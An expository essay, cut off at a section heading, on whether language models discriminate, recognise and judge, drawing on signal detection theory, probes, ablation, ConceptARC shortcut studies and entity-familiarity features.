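# Whether language models discriminate, recognise and judge, and how to tell articulate output from understanding

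## How a language model produces an answer, and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. People describe what these systems do in the words they use for one another: the model recognised my question, it can tell a good argument from a bad one, it judged the essay to be weak. These are three different claims, and each is also different from the claim that the model produces fluent and apt words, which few people now dispute. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about which of the three are true of language models. They disagree partly about what the verbs mean and partly about how to interpret the experiments.

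### From prompt to answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives each piece an identifying number. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

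At the end of this process the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, *P*(next token | all the tokens so far). After "To be or not to", the token "be" would probably have the highest probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The pick often involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a single answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of it.

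The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but, according to Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training teaches it to do both, first with examples of prompts and suitable responses and then with human rankings of its own responses. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter over them.

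The most advanced models also go through training that leads them to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, which lets a model solve problems that need many steps in sequence. Millière and Buckner warn against treating a chain of thought as a record of the reasons behind an answer. They cite experiments in which the logical validity of the intermediate text had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct. In some cases, models performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

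### An argument that begs the question

Suppose someone asks a model whether this argument begs the question: "He is honest, because he says so himself." In logic, an argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. The Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question* observes that journalists and editors usually use the phrase to mean "raise the question", so anyone answering must first decide which sense is meant.

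The plainest cases use the conclusion, reworded, as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that free speech benefits the state because liberty of expression is good for the community. The honesty argument is less plain because its premise, that the man says he is honest, does not restate the conclusion and could be true of a liar. The argument is circular because it also assumes, without saying so, that what he says about himself is true, and only someone who already thought him honest would grant that.

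The example has a long history. In a 1785 text, available in modernised English from Early Modern Texts, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid called it absurd to prove by reasoning that our reason is not deceptive, just as it would be absurd to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. In the same passage he accuses Descartes of begging the question, because Descartes relied on his own faculties to prove that a truthful God had made those faculties trustworthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses Reid's comparison using the philosopher William Alston's term "epistemic circularity". An argument is epistemically circular when it defends a source of belief with premises that rest on that same source, even though the conclusion is not among the premises. Someone who thinks an argument begs the question only when its conclusion is among its premises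 could therefore defend answering "no" to the query. Most people would answer "yes", with better reason, because the argument could persuade only someone who already accepted its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that definitions of the fallacies are often disputed, and it counts begging the question as a fault in how an argument supports belief rather than in its logic.

A model could do several things with the honesty argument. It could discriminate, which here means reliably answering "yes" to circular arguments and "no" to others. This can be a very simple ability, since a thermostat also responds reliably to a difference. The model could recognise the argument as another case of a named fallacy that is related to other familiar ones. It could judge, which means deciding that the argument begs the question and keeping to that verdict when the user merely disapproves,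 but giving it up when the user offers a good reason. Or it could articulate, for instance by reciting the textbook definition.

None of these obviously guarantees the others. A student can memorise the definition of circular reasoning and still miss it in a newspaper column, while someone who has never heard the term can spot it every time. A system might sort arguments correctly by their wording without understanding circularity, and it might consistently give the same verdict even if that verdict is a guess.

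Experiments on fallacies give some early signs that the same gaps occur in models. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to assign short fallacious texts to one of 13 classes. Given only the names of the classes, the models were right 55.8 to 62.7 per cent of the time. With a definition of every fallacy added to the prompt, the range was 57.5 to 65.0 per cent. The largest gain for any model was 3.3 points, and two models did slightly worse. Patterns that the researchers had a model extract from worked examples helped more, with scores of 63.5 to 73.2 per cent. These results suggest that having a definition does little to help a model apply it, but they bear only indirectly on what a model can do with a definition of its own, because the researchers supplied the definitions.

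The ability to detect a flaw in an argument can also be separate from the ability to say what the flaw is. For *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 502 posts with faulty logic from an online forum, labelled them with 14 types of fallacy, including begging the question, and generated further examples with a program. They asked nine models to say whether a sentence contained a fallacy and to name the type. The models that write a chain of thought often did worse than the others at detecting fallacies, because they found fallacies where there were none, but they generally did better at naming the type.

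### Competence and performance

Such results raise an older problem about what a test score shows. Following Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction, cognitive scientists separate competence (an underlying ability) from performance (what a system does on a given occasion). Performance is evidence of competence, but further facts can overturn that evidence. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can perform well without the underlying competence, or badly despite having it.

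When asked whether "He is honest, because he says so himself" begs the question, a model can correctly answer "yes" without being able to recognise the fallacy. Logic textbooks print examples like this with the answer underneath, and the model's pretraining data may have included one. Or the model may have learned that the words "because he says so himself" tend to go with the label "begging the question". Changing the argument to "He is left-handed, because he says so himself" would test for this. The new argument doesn't beg the question, since we can take a man's word about his hands without first assuming that he is left-handed. A model that answers "yes" for both arguments is relying on the wording.

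A model can also have the competence and still fail for an unrelated reason. If it takes "begs the question" to mean "raises the question", as journalists use it, it may reply that the argument raises a question about the man's character. That reply misses the point of the query, but we learn little from it about the model's grasp of circular arguments. The fallacy test that Papadopulos and colleagues used contains a similar obstacle. Its makers filed slippery-slope arguments under "hasty generalization", and cases of shifting the burden of proof under "intentional fallacy". A model that recognised a slippery slope, but had only the list of names, still had to guess which name the test's makers had filed it under.

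It can be hard to tell the kinds of error apart. Keller and Eisenmann review a dispute about theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what she thinks is inside. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on published tests of this kind. Critics replied that the tests had probably been in the training data, and when Chen and colleagues wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. In 2023, Ullman had already tried a version with a transparent bag, so that the character could see the popcorn. The earlier model GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had fooled her, which looks like the result of a memorised pattern.

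In 2025, Pi and colleagues analysed the errors that models made on Ullman's versions. They found that many came from a failure to infer that a transparent bag shows its contents, and that stating this outright removed many of the mistakes. On that interpretation, the models lacked knowledge about bags but handled beliefs better than they had seemed to. The finding does not fully settle the matter, because a prompt that says the character can see the popcorn also supplies part of the inference that the test requires. The models in this dispute are several generations old, but the same difficulty of interpretation is not limited to them.

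### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner reject the popular argument that a language model cannot judge an argument or recognise anything because it only predicts the next token, which would make all this testing unnecessary. They call this the redescription fallacy. They say it overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more serious, because correcting only the first would leave the argument intact for base models. A network that learned only to predict text may have acquired the means to translate or to solve mathematical problems along the way, because those abilities improve its predictions. An earlier paper by the same two philosophers, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), defined the fallacy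 more broadly to include dismissals of models as mere statistics or mere linear algebra.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone who reduces a model to token prediction does not reduce it further, to linear algebra, and call it a number cruncher. The natural answer is that predicting tokens is what the network does because training optimised it for that. But then later training, which optimises it for answering users' questions, should count as well. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop it as one. Their contrasting case is WD-40, which many people use as a lubricant although its makers designed it to displace water and never reworked the basic product for lubrication.

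This argument establishes what a system is for, but a system can serve to settle a question without judging anything, as a referee's coin does when it settles which side kicks off. Their other argument, about explanation, establishes more. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and a model trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first answers well about pitching records and poorly about whisking eggs. The explanation has to come from what each model has learned.

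Not everyone who insists that language models predict the next token commits the fallacy. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, calls this "an engineering fact", but he adds that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before. He is making a claim about how the model solves these problems, without denying that it solves them.

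Rejecting the fallacy removes one argument against attributing these capacities to models but gives no reason to attribute them. The training objective may still limit what a model can learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a next-token predictor can fail on the kind of data it trained on, however many samples it had. Millière and Buckner accept that mathematical proofs set bounds on what networks of the current design can compute without modifications. They also take seriously a sceptical argument that does not mention tokens. Its crude form, that models look up stored answers, fails because models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The better form is that models do well on cases close to those they trained on and unreliably on cases further away. Applied to the honesty argument, it yields the testable prediction that a model will spot the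 circularity in textbook examples and miss it in an unfamiliar setting, such as a long grant application. The "stochastic parrots" charge is different and concerns whether models have any access to what words mean.

### Two broad answers

Behind the disputes about particular tests lie two general views of what the verbs are doing when people apply them to models.

On the first view, they apply literally. In their 2025 defence of this view, summarised by Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from our ordinary practice of telling when someone has answered a question. The practice is reliable with people, and when we apply it to language models, we constantly find that they literally answer questions too. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that a model answered also justifies us in saying that it has them. The view needs no special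 theory of machine minds, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat the same behaviour differently in people and models. A critic can reply that the practice developed among speakers in whom fluent answers came with the rest of a mind. The dispute is over whether it remains reliable for systems that learned from human text to produce human-like text.

On the second view, the verbs describe only how the output strikes us. The stricter version holds that "the model judged the argument to be circular" is a category error, because it applies the verb to the wrong kind of thing. We make this error because we readily see human traits in whatever talks to us. A milder version, fictionalism, lets us keep talking this way as a useful pretence that makes conversation with the system easier without committing us to any claim about its states. The second view explains well why fluent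 text impresses us more than it should. But it is hard to say, on this view, what would count as a model really judging something. If no performance and no discovery about a model's inner workings could ever show that it had judged something, then the claim that models do not judge does not depend on what models are like.

Some positions fall in between. Lin grants that models have a functional understanding, at least in bounded domains, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in a 2024 paper that Millière and Buckner also discuss, think the evidence for genuine internal representations is strong but doubt that these amount to beliefs, since a model's answers can shift with the phrasing of the prompt. This sensitivity to phrasing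 matters more for some of the verbs than for others. If a model calls the honesty argument circular, then calls it sound when the user rephrases the question slightly, it is hard to say that it had reached a verdict. It might still sort most such arguments correctly, so someone could consistently hold that it literally discriminates circular arguments from others but doesn't judge any of them.

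## Discriminating: responding differently to different cases

*The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, by the philosopher Robert Brandom, uses the term "reliable differential responsive disposition" for what a model has when it discriminates circular arguments from others. Brandom takes the idea from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that reporting an observation combines the ability to respond differently to different stimuli with the ability to treat the response as a claim that can serve as a reason and may need reasons itself.

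Very simple things have the disposition. Iron has it because it rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and a thermostat has it because it switches the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a green disc, and nothing for pecking at a red one, soon pecks only at green discs, including ones it has never seen. The definition covers both learned dispositions, like the pigeon's, and built-in ones, like the thermostat's, and it doesn't require the pigeon to have a concept of colour. Brandom considers the disposition necessary for knowledge by observation but far from sufficient, since a parrot that utters "That's red" at red things also has it.

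Before we can say that a model discriminates between cases, we have to know how reliable its responses are and which difference between the cases causes them. Reliability is easier to measure, but the obvious measure, the share of correct answers, can be misleading.

### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose we show a system a hundred arguments, half of them circular, and ask whether each one is circular. Its score depends on how well it separates the two kinds and on how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these separately. It assumes that each argument produces some amount of evidence in the system, and that the system answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Circular arguments tend to produce more evidence than the others, but the amounts vary, so the two distributions overlap. The sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between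 the means of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means.

Both can be estimated from the hit rate *H* (the share of circular arguments that get a "yes") and the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of the other arguments that get a "yes"). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

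*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84. A *d'* of 0 means the system answers "yes" equally often to both kinds. A negative *c* means it is biased towards answering "yes".

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct out of 100 | *d'* | *c* |
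|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 20% | 80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| System B | 95% | 45% | 75 | 1.77 | −0.76 |

System B catches nearly every circular argument but also says "yes" to almost half of the non-circular ones. It gets five fewer answers right than system A, yet separates the two kinds of argument at least as well. Its errors come from a low threshold. With the threshold at the midpoint and nothing else changed, B would get about 81 right. The ranking by accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 90 of the hundred arguments were circular, A would still get 80 right, but B would get 91.

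We should not put much weight on the small gap between 1.68 and 1.77, because the formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found that the assumption failed for all three. When the evidence varies more for one kind, a *d'* computed from a single pair of rates changes as the threshold moves, even if the system separates the cases as well as before. Graded responses, such as confidence ratings, avoid this problem because they let us compute how often a randomly chosen circular argument gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen argument of the other kind. This proportion, called the AUC, is 0.5 for a system that cannot separate the two.

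Real models show the same pattern as systems A and B. Dong and colleagues compared two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should. The models had almost identical scores, 0.65 and 0.64, and were about equally good at distinguishing cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models therefore need opposite corrections, which can't be seen from the scores alone.

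A model that tends to answer "no" may need a lot of evidence before it says "yes", or it may just favour the word "No". To tell these apart, Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was a wise choice and, in reversed wordings, whether it was a mistake. A model that is reluctant to use the tool should answer "no" to the original question and "yes" to the reversed one, while a model that favours the word "No" should answer "no" to both. In four models, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word. The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers subtracted that preference.

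A strong bias towards one answer can almost completely hide a model's ability to discriminate between cases. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work in which Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. With every version of the prompt, each model labelled at most 16 per cent of the AI messages as AI-written. Claude's confidence ratings still tended to rank AI messages above human ones, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90. The ratings of the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, tended to rank them the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34.

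### Minimal pairs

Much of the evidence that language models discriminate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences comes from tests that do not ask the model anything. Researchers build minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single feature. Millière and Buckner give the example of "The keys to the cabinet", which a model can continue with "are" or "is". A model that is sensitive to subject–verb agreement should satisfy

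*P*("are" | "The keys to the cabinet") > *P*("is" | "The keys to the cabinet").

The word "cabinet" is there as a trap, because a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would prefer "is".

One pair of this kind proves little, since a model might favour "are" regardless of the subject. Swapping the numbers tests for this. After "The key to the cabinets", the model should prefer "is", and one that always favours "are" will fail. A model might also choose correctly because it has read many similar sentences. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other. These models still chose the right verb in new sentences where many words separated the two.

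A comparison of probabilities might reveal a discrimination that a direct question misses. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must interpret the question, connect agreement with the word "grammatical" and turn the result into a "yes" or "no", a step that the biases described above affect. Continuing the sentence requires none of this, and it is also what the network was pretrained to do. Laubrock cites a 2023 study by Hu and Levy as evidence that prompting a model for a judgment can underestimate its knowledge.

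Comparing probabilities helps less when the words compared are answers to a question. In the main part of the study, Laubrock gave six small open models and their post-trained versions three sets of German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries) and compared the probabilities of the answers "human" and "AI". In 23 of 36 conditions, the model favoured the same answer for more than 95 per cent of the texts. One base model, OLMo 2, chose "AI" for 89 per cent of the chat messages when the options were in one order, and for none when they were reversed.

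Even where the favoured answer hardly changed, the strength of the preference varied between texts, so it could still have separated human-written texts from AI-written ones. Often it did not, and many values of *d'* were close to 0. Some were clearly negative, such as −0.81 for the post-trained Gemma 3 12B on the chat messages, where the model's preference for "AI" was generally stronger for texts that people had written. A bias cannot explain this, because it moves the preference for all texts in the same direction.

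### Information and use

A model that fails such a test may still register the difference somewhere in its activations. To define what would count as evidence of this, Millière and Buckner use two conditions on which philosophical theories of representation have converged. An internal state must reliably carry information about the feature (the information condition), and that information must guide the system's later processing and behaviour (the use condition). They use grammatical number to show how to test both conditions.

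To test whether a model's activations contain a piece of information, researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier. For example, they run sentences with singular and plural subjects through the model, record the activations at one layer and train the probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but this does not show that the model uses it.

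Laubrock's probes did much better than the same models' answers, with a median *d'* of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models were a little like people with blindsight, who can guess correctly about objects they say they cannot see. However, classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, with a *d'* of 1.73 for the chat messages. A probe on the average of the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. The information was in the texts' vocabulary, so we should expect to find it in the activations of any network that processes them. A probe may therefore succeed more because of the texts than because of the model.

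Some studies look for structure in a model's activations without testing whether the model uses it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave models puzzles in which they had to work out how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. At the best layer of Qwen3.5-27B, activations for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, lay closer together than those for puzzles with different operations in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Controlling for how the grids looked reduced the figure only to 71.6 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues say the finding is correlational and that they have not established whether the model relies on this structure.

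A negative result of this type is just as hard to interpret. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) found that the activations of GPT-OSS-20B clearly separated sentences about computer science from sentences by or about Shakespeare, but hardly separated hateful tweets from other tweets. Their main measure compares distances across all 2,880 dimensions of the activations. A probe could still find a difference along one direction that this measure would miss.

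Researchers use ablation to test whether a model relies on information about grammatical number. They erase that information from the activations, leave everything else as intact as they can, and let the model finish its computation. If it then makes errors in subject-verb agreement that it didn't make before, it was relying on the erased information. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues obtained this result in 2022. The result is convincing only if the ablation is selective, since general damage to the activations would also disrupt agreement. Even a selective ablation shows only that the internal state plays a causal role, not that there is anything the state can get right or wrong.

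Researchers can use a corrective intervention to investigate what caused an error. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. It may have represented the subject as plural, or something may have gone wrong later. If the probe classifies the activations as plural, researchers can shift them towards values it classifies as singular. If the model then predicts a singular verb, that is some evidence that wrong information about number caused the mistake. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the shift might directly make singular verbs more likely, however the model had represented the subject. Calling the original state wrong also assumes an account of what the state is supposed to track, which no intervention can provide.

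Laubrock also found a task on which post-training mainly changed how models used information they already had. The models had to say whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could decode the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it, while those of the post-trained versions did. To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations between the two versions of a model at selected places. From the middle layers onwards, the improvement depended on the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced.

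### Which difference?

Any two sets of examples differ in more than one way, so a model may pass a test of circularity by responding to the phrase "because he says so himself", or a test of authorship by responding to long words. Computer scientists call such a cue a shortcut when it correlates with the right answer and a system uses it instead of the property being tested. Ablation doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model's output can causally depend on the wrong cue.

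A cue that marks a text as AI-written in a newspaper can mark it as human in a chat. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper segments to the chat messages, they sorted the texts the wrong way round, with a median *d'* of about −0.5 in the Gemma models. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model's answers improved on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. Someone who tested this model only on newspapers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned to discriminate AI-written texts in general.

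Dong and colleagues designed their questions so that a model cannot succeed by always approving of the same tool. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. Another question puts the same humidifier in a dangerously wet room, where the answer reverses. A fixed rule calculates how much closer each action brings the room to normal. In most of the 21 models whose thresholds the researchers could locate, the rate of "yes" answers jumped between actions that made things slightly worse and actions that made them neither better nor worse, and was flat on either side of the jump. These models accepted a humidifier that turned a slightly dry room into a slightly damp one about as often as they accepted a useful one.

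The models seem to have separated harmful actions from harmless ones, although the question was about wise ones. Even this description may need correction, because every useless action in the set slightly overshot the goal. Models did hold back when the room was already normal or the tool lacked something it needed.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked whether models were using shortcuts by asking them to state the rules behind their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and applies it to a new grid. They gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as grids of digits, with each digit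 standing for a colour. With a medium reasoning budget and no external tools, o3 got 77 per cent of the grids right, compared with 73 per cent for people who had worked on the same puzzles as images.

The researchers then read each rule and checked whether it captured the intended concept, fitted the examples through some other pattern, or failed to fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer for the test grid, but it depends on the size of the digits, which the researchers intended as arbitrary labels for the colours.

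When the models could also use the programming language Python, about 27 per cent of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is less certain, because about 19 per cent of the human rules for correct grids could not be classified, and nobody had collected rules for incorrect grids. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they, like the models, saw digits. They object to inferring humanlike abstraction from high accuracy, and that objection holds regardless of how people would perform.

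A stated rule may not reflect how a model solved the puzzle. In over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid matched its rule, whether or not the grid was correct. This makes the rules a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles, although a model could have reached an answer in another way and then produced a rule to fit it. The models also did not follow fixed strategies. In three runs on the same 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of the puzzles.

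When the models saw the puzzles as images, accuracy instead understated their ability to discriminate, because they often picked out the right difference but then failed to draw the correct grid. With Python, o3 produced the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent.

Testing the same rule on many cases can also expose shortcuts, since a rule that fits a few grids by accident should fail on others. Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. It solved 63 per cent of all test grids. If those successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1 per cent of the puzzles,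 so it seems to have found a rule that works for every grid in a fair number of them. In the rest, it may have found only a partial rule, or applied the right rule with mistakes, because a single wrong cell counts as a failure.

A separate result supports the idea that too few examples encourage partial rules. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch fully solved 2 per cent of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and 58 per cent when trained on 24.

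### The problem of error

So far we have assumed there is a fact about which difference a system is supposed to track. Millière and Buckner use a well-known example to show why this needs explaining. A frog snaps at flies and occasionally at bees. Suppose a state in its brain triggers the snap. If that state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee.

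We could use the same reasoning to excuse any error by any system. If a model calls "He is left-handed, because he says so himself" circular, we could say that it has correctly detected an argument that is either circular or contains the words "because he says so himself". We can extend the description to cover whatever the model responds to, so that every response counts as correct. We would then learn nothing about circularity in particular from its responses. To say that a system discriminates flies, or circular arguments, we need a standard by which some of its responses are wrong.

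Many philosophers find this standard in a state's function, meaning what evolution or learning selected it to do. If catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive, then snapping at a bee is a mistake. Buckner has proposed a forward-looking alternative, in which a state represents whatever the system's own error correction is making it better at indicating. Either approach works fairly well for grammatical number in language models. Next-token prediction rewards a network for tracking whether the subject is singular or plural, so a state that registers a singular subject as plural is wrong by the standard of that training.

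The function of a state that responds to circular arguments would be harder to establish. If circularity and certain stock phrases always occurred together in the training examples, training rewarded the network equally for tracking either one, so we can't tell from its training history which one the state has the function of tracking. Post-training might settle this in some cases, because people who rank a model's answers can mark down those that respond to the phrase instead of the fallacy when only one of the two is present. Millière and Buckner report a related argument by Mollo and Millière, who think training on human preferences can give internal states the function of tracking facts about the world. On the face of it, predicting text does not give them that function.

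### What a reliable response establishes

By this standard, language models discriminate some things. The case is strongest for grammatical number, where the results from minimal pairs and interventions agree and training supplies a plausible standard of error. This evidence counts against the old view, which Millière and Buckner trace to Noam Chomsky, that a system could not learn grammatical structure from the statistics of text alone. For other properties, the claim has to be more specific. Qwen3.5-27B discriminates the right features in some grid puzzles but not in others, and a model that sorts newspaper articles by authorship may fail completely with chat messages.

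But even a very simple system can discriminate. In all three of Laubrock's sets of texts, counting words separated AI from human writing better than any model's answers did, and a program that counts words has no concept of an author. The capacity for error doesn't set a language model apart from a thermostat either. A thermostat's makers gave it the function of tracking the temperature, and it gets the temperature wrong when it is next to a lamp.

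A failure to discriminate would be more informative than a success, because a model that responds to circular arguments exactly as it does to all others cannot be recognising them. But a low score on a set of yes/no questions does not establish such a failure. The model may have a strong bias towards one answer, or may not use relevant information in its activations.

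## Recognising: a thing met before, a kind of case, a question

Recognising can mean finding something familiar, as when we know we have seen a face before, even if we can't say whose it is. It can also mean identifying an individual, as when we recognise a man as our dentist, or placing something in a kind, as when we recognise a bird as a heron although we have never seen that bird before. People who say that a language model "recognised" a name or a question rarely specify which they mean.

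### The man on the bus

A person can find something familiar without being able to identify it. The psychologist George Mandler, in *Recognizing* (1980), gives the example of a passenger who sees a man on a bus and is sure of having seen him before, but cannot say who he is. The passenger tries out contexts (is he from work, or a film star, or the milkman?) before realising that the man is the butcher from the supermarket. The man seemed familiar at once, but identifying him took a search that might have failed. MacLeod (2020), in *The Butcher on the Bus*, found nearly the same story in a 1953 textbook by Charles Osgood, where a man in a theatre queue turns out to work at the meat market. MacLeod wonders whether Mandler had come across Osgood's version and remembered the story but not its source.

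Mandler thinks recognition involves two processes. Repeated exposure binds the features of a thing more tightly together in memory, and we experience this as familiarity. To identify the thing, we have to retrieve how it relates to other things, including its name, its function and the places where we usually find it. In a 1969 experiment, Mandler and two colleagues had people sort unrelated words into categories of their own choosing. The number of categories someone used was closely related to how many words they later recalled. It had little to do with how well they recognised the words straight afterwards, but its effect on recognition grew over the next five weeks. Mandler's explanation is that familiarity fades faster than the organisation people gave the words, so they come to rely more on retrieval.

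Mandler admits that familiarity without identification is unusual in everyday life and seems not to occur in the laboratory. Tunney, Mullett and colleagues (2012), in *Does the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?*, call the butcher "a rhetorical device or hypothetical phenomenon" and use signal detection theory to ask whether explaining it requires two memory processes. Even if a single process produces both familiarity and identification, being sure that we have met a man is different from knowing who he is.

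Recognising what kind of thing something is doesn't require having met that particular thing before. A logic student can see the argument "He is honest, because he says so himself" for the first time and recognise it as begging the question. Another student may have read the same sentence ten times and find it familiar without noticing what kind of argument it is. When a model labels a textbook example correctly, it may have recognised the kind of argument, or the example may only be familiar to it.

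### Familiar names

Researchers have found something like familiarity in the activations of language models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, and the best of them separated the two for all four types of name. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and another responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine", an invented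 Beatles song.

These features influence whether the model answers. When the researchers amplified the unknown-name feature in the smaller model's chat version, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, well above its usual rate. Amplifying the known-name feature made refusals only slightly less common, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers pushed the activations by about twice their normal size, so these results may show more about what the features can do than about what they normally do. There is better evidence of the unknown-name feature's normal role from a different intervention, in which the researchers altered the model's weights so that nothing in it could write to that feature. The model then declined far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama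 3.1 8B.

The features came from the base model, before the post-training that teaches a chat model to decline. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing distinction between names.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). In the contexts they traced, features for "can't answer the question" were active and names counted as unknown by default. Features for familiar names switched off this default, which let the model answer. The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that this had happened when the model invented a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar. They chose to present cases where their methods worked, so we can't tell from these cases how many invented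 answers arise this way.

Later work has extended these findings to other languages. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) adapts the approach to Polish and treats familiarity as a matter of degree. An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a case in Arabic where the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the model with the known-name features still worked in that case, which suggests that they track whether the model has any information about a name, even if that information is wrong.

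### Is familiarity enough?

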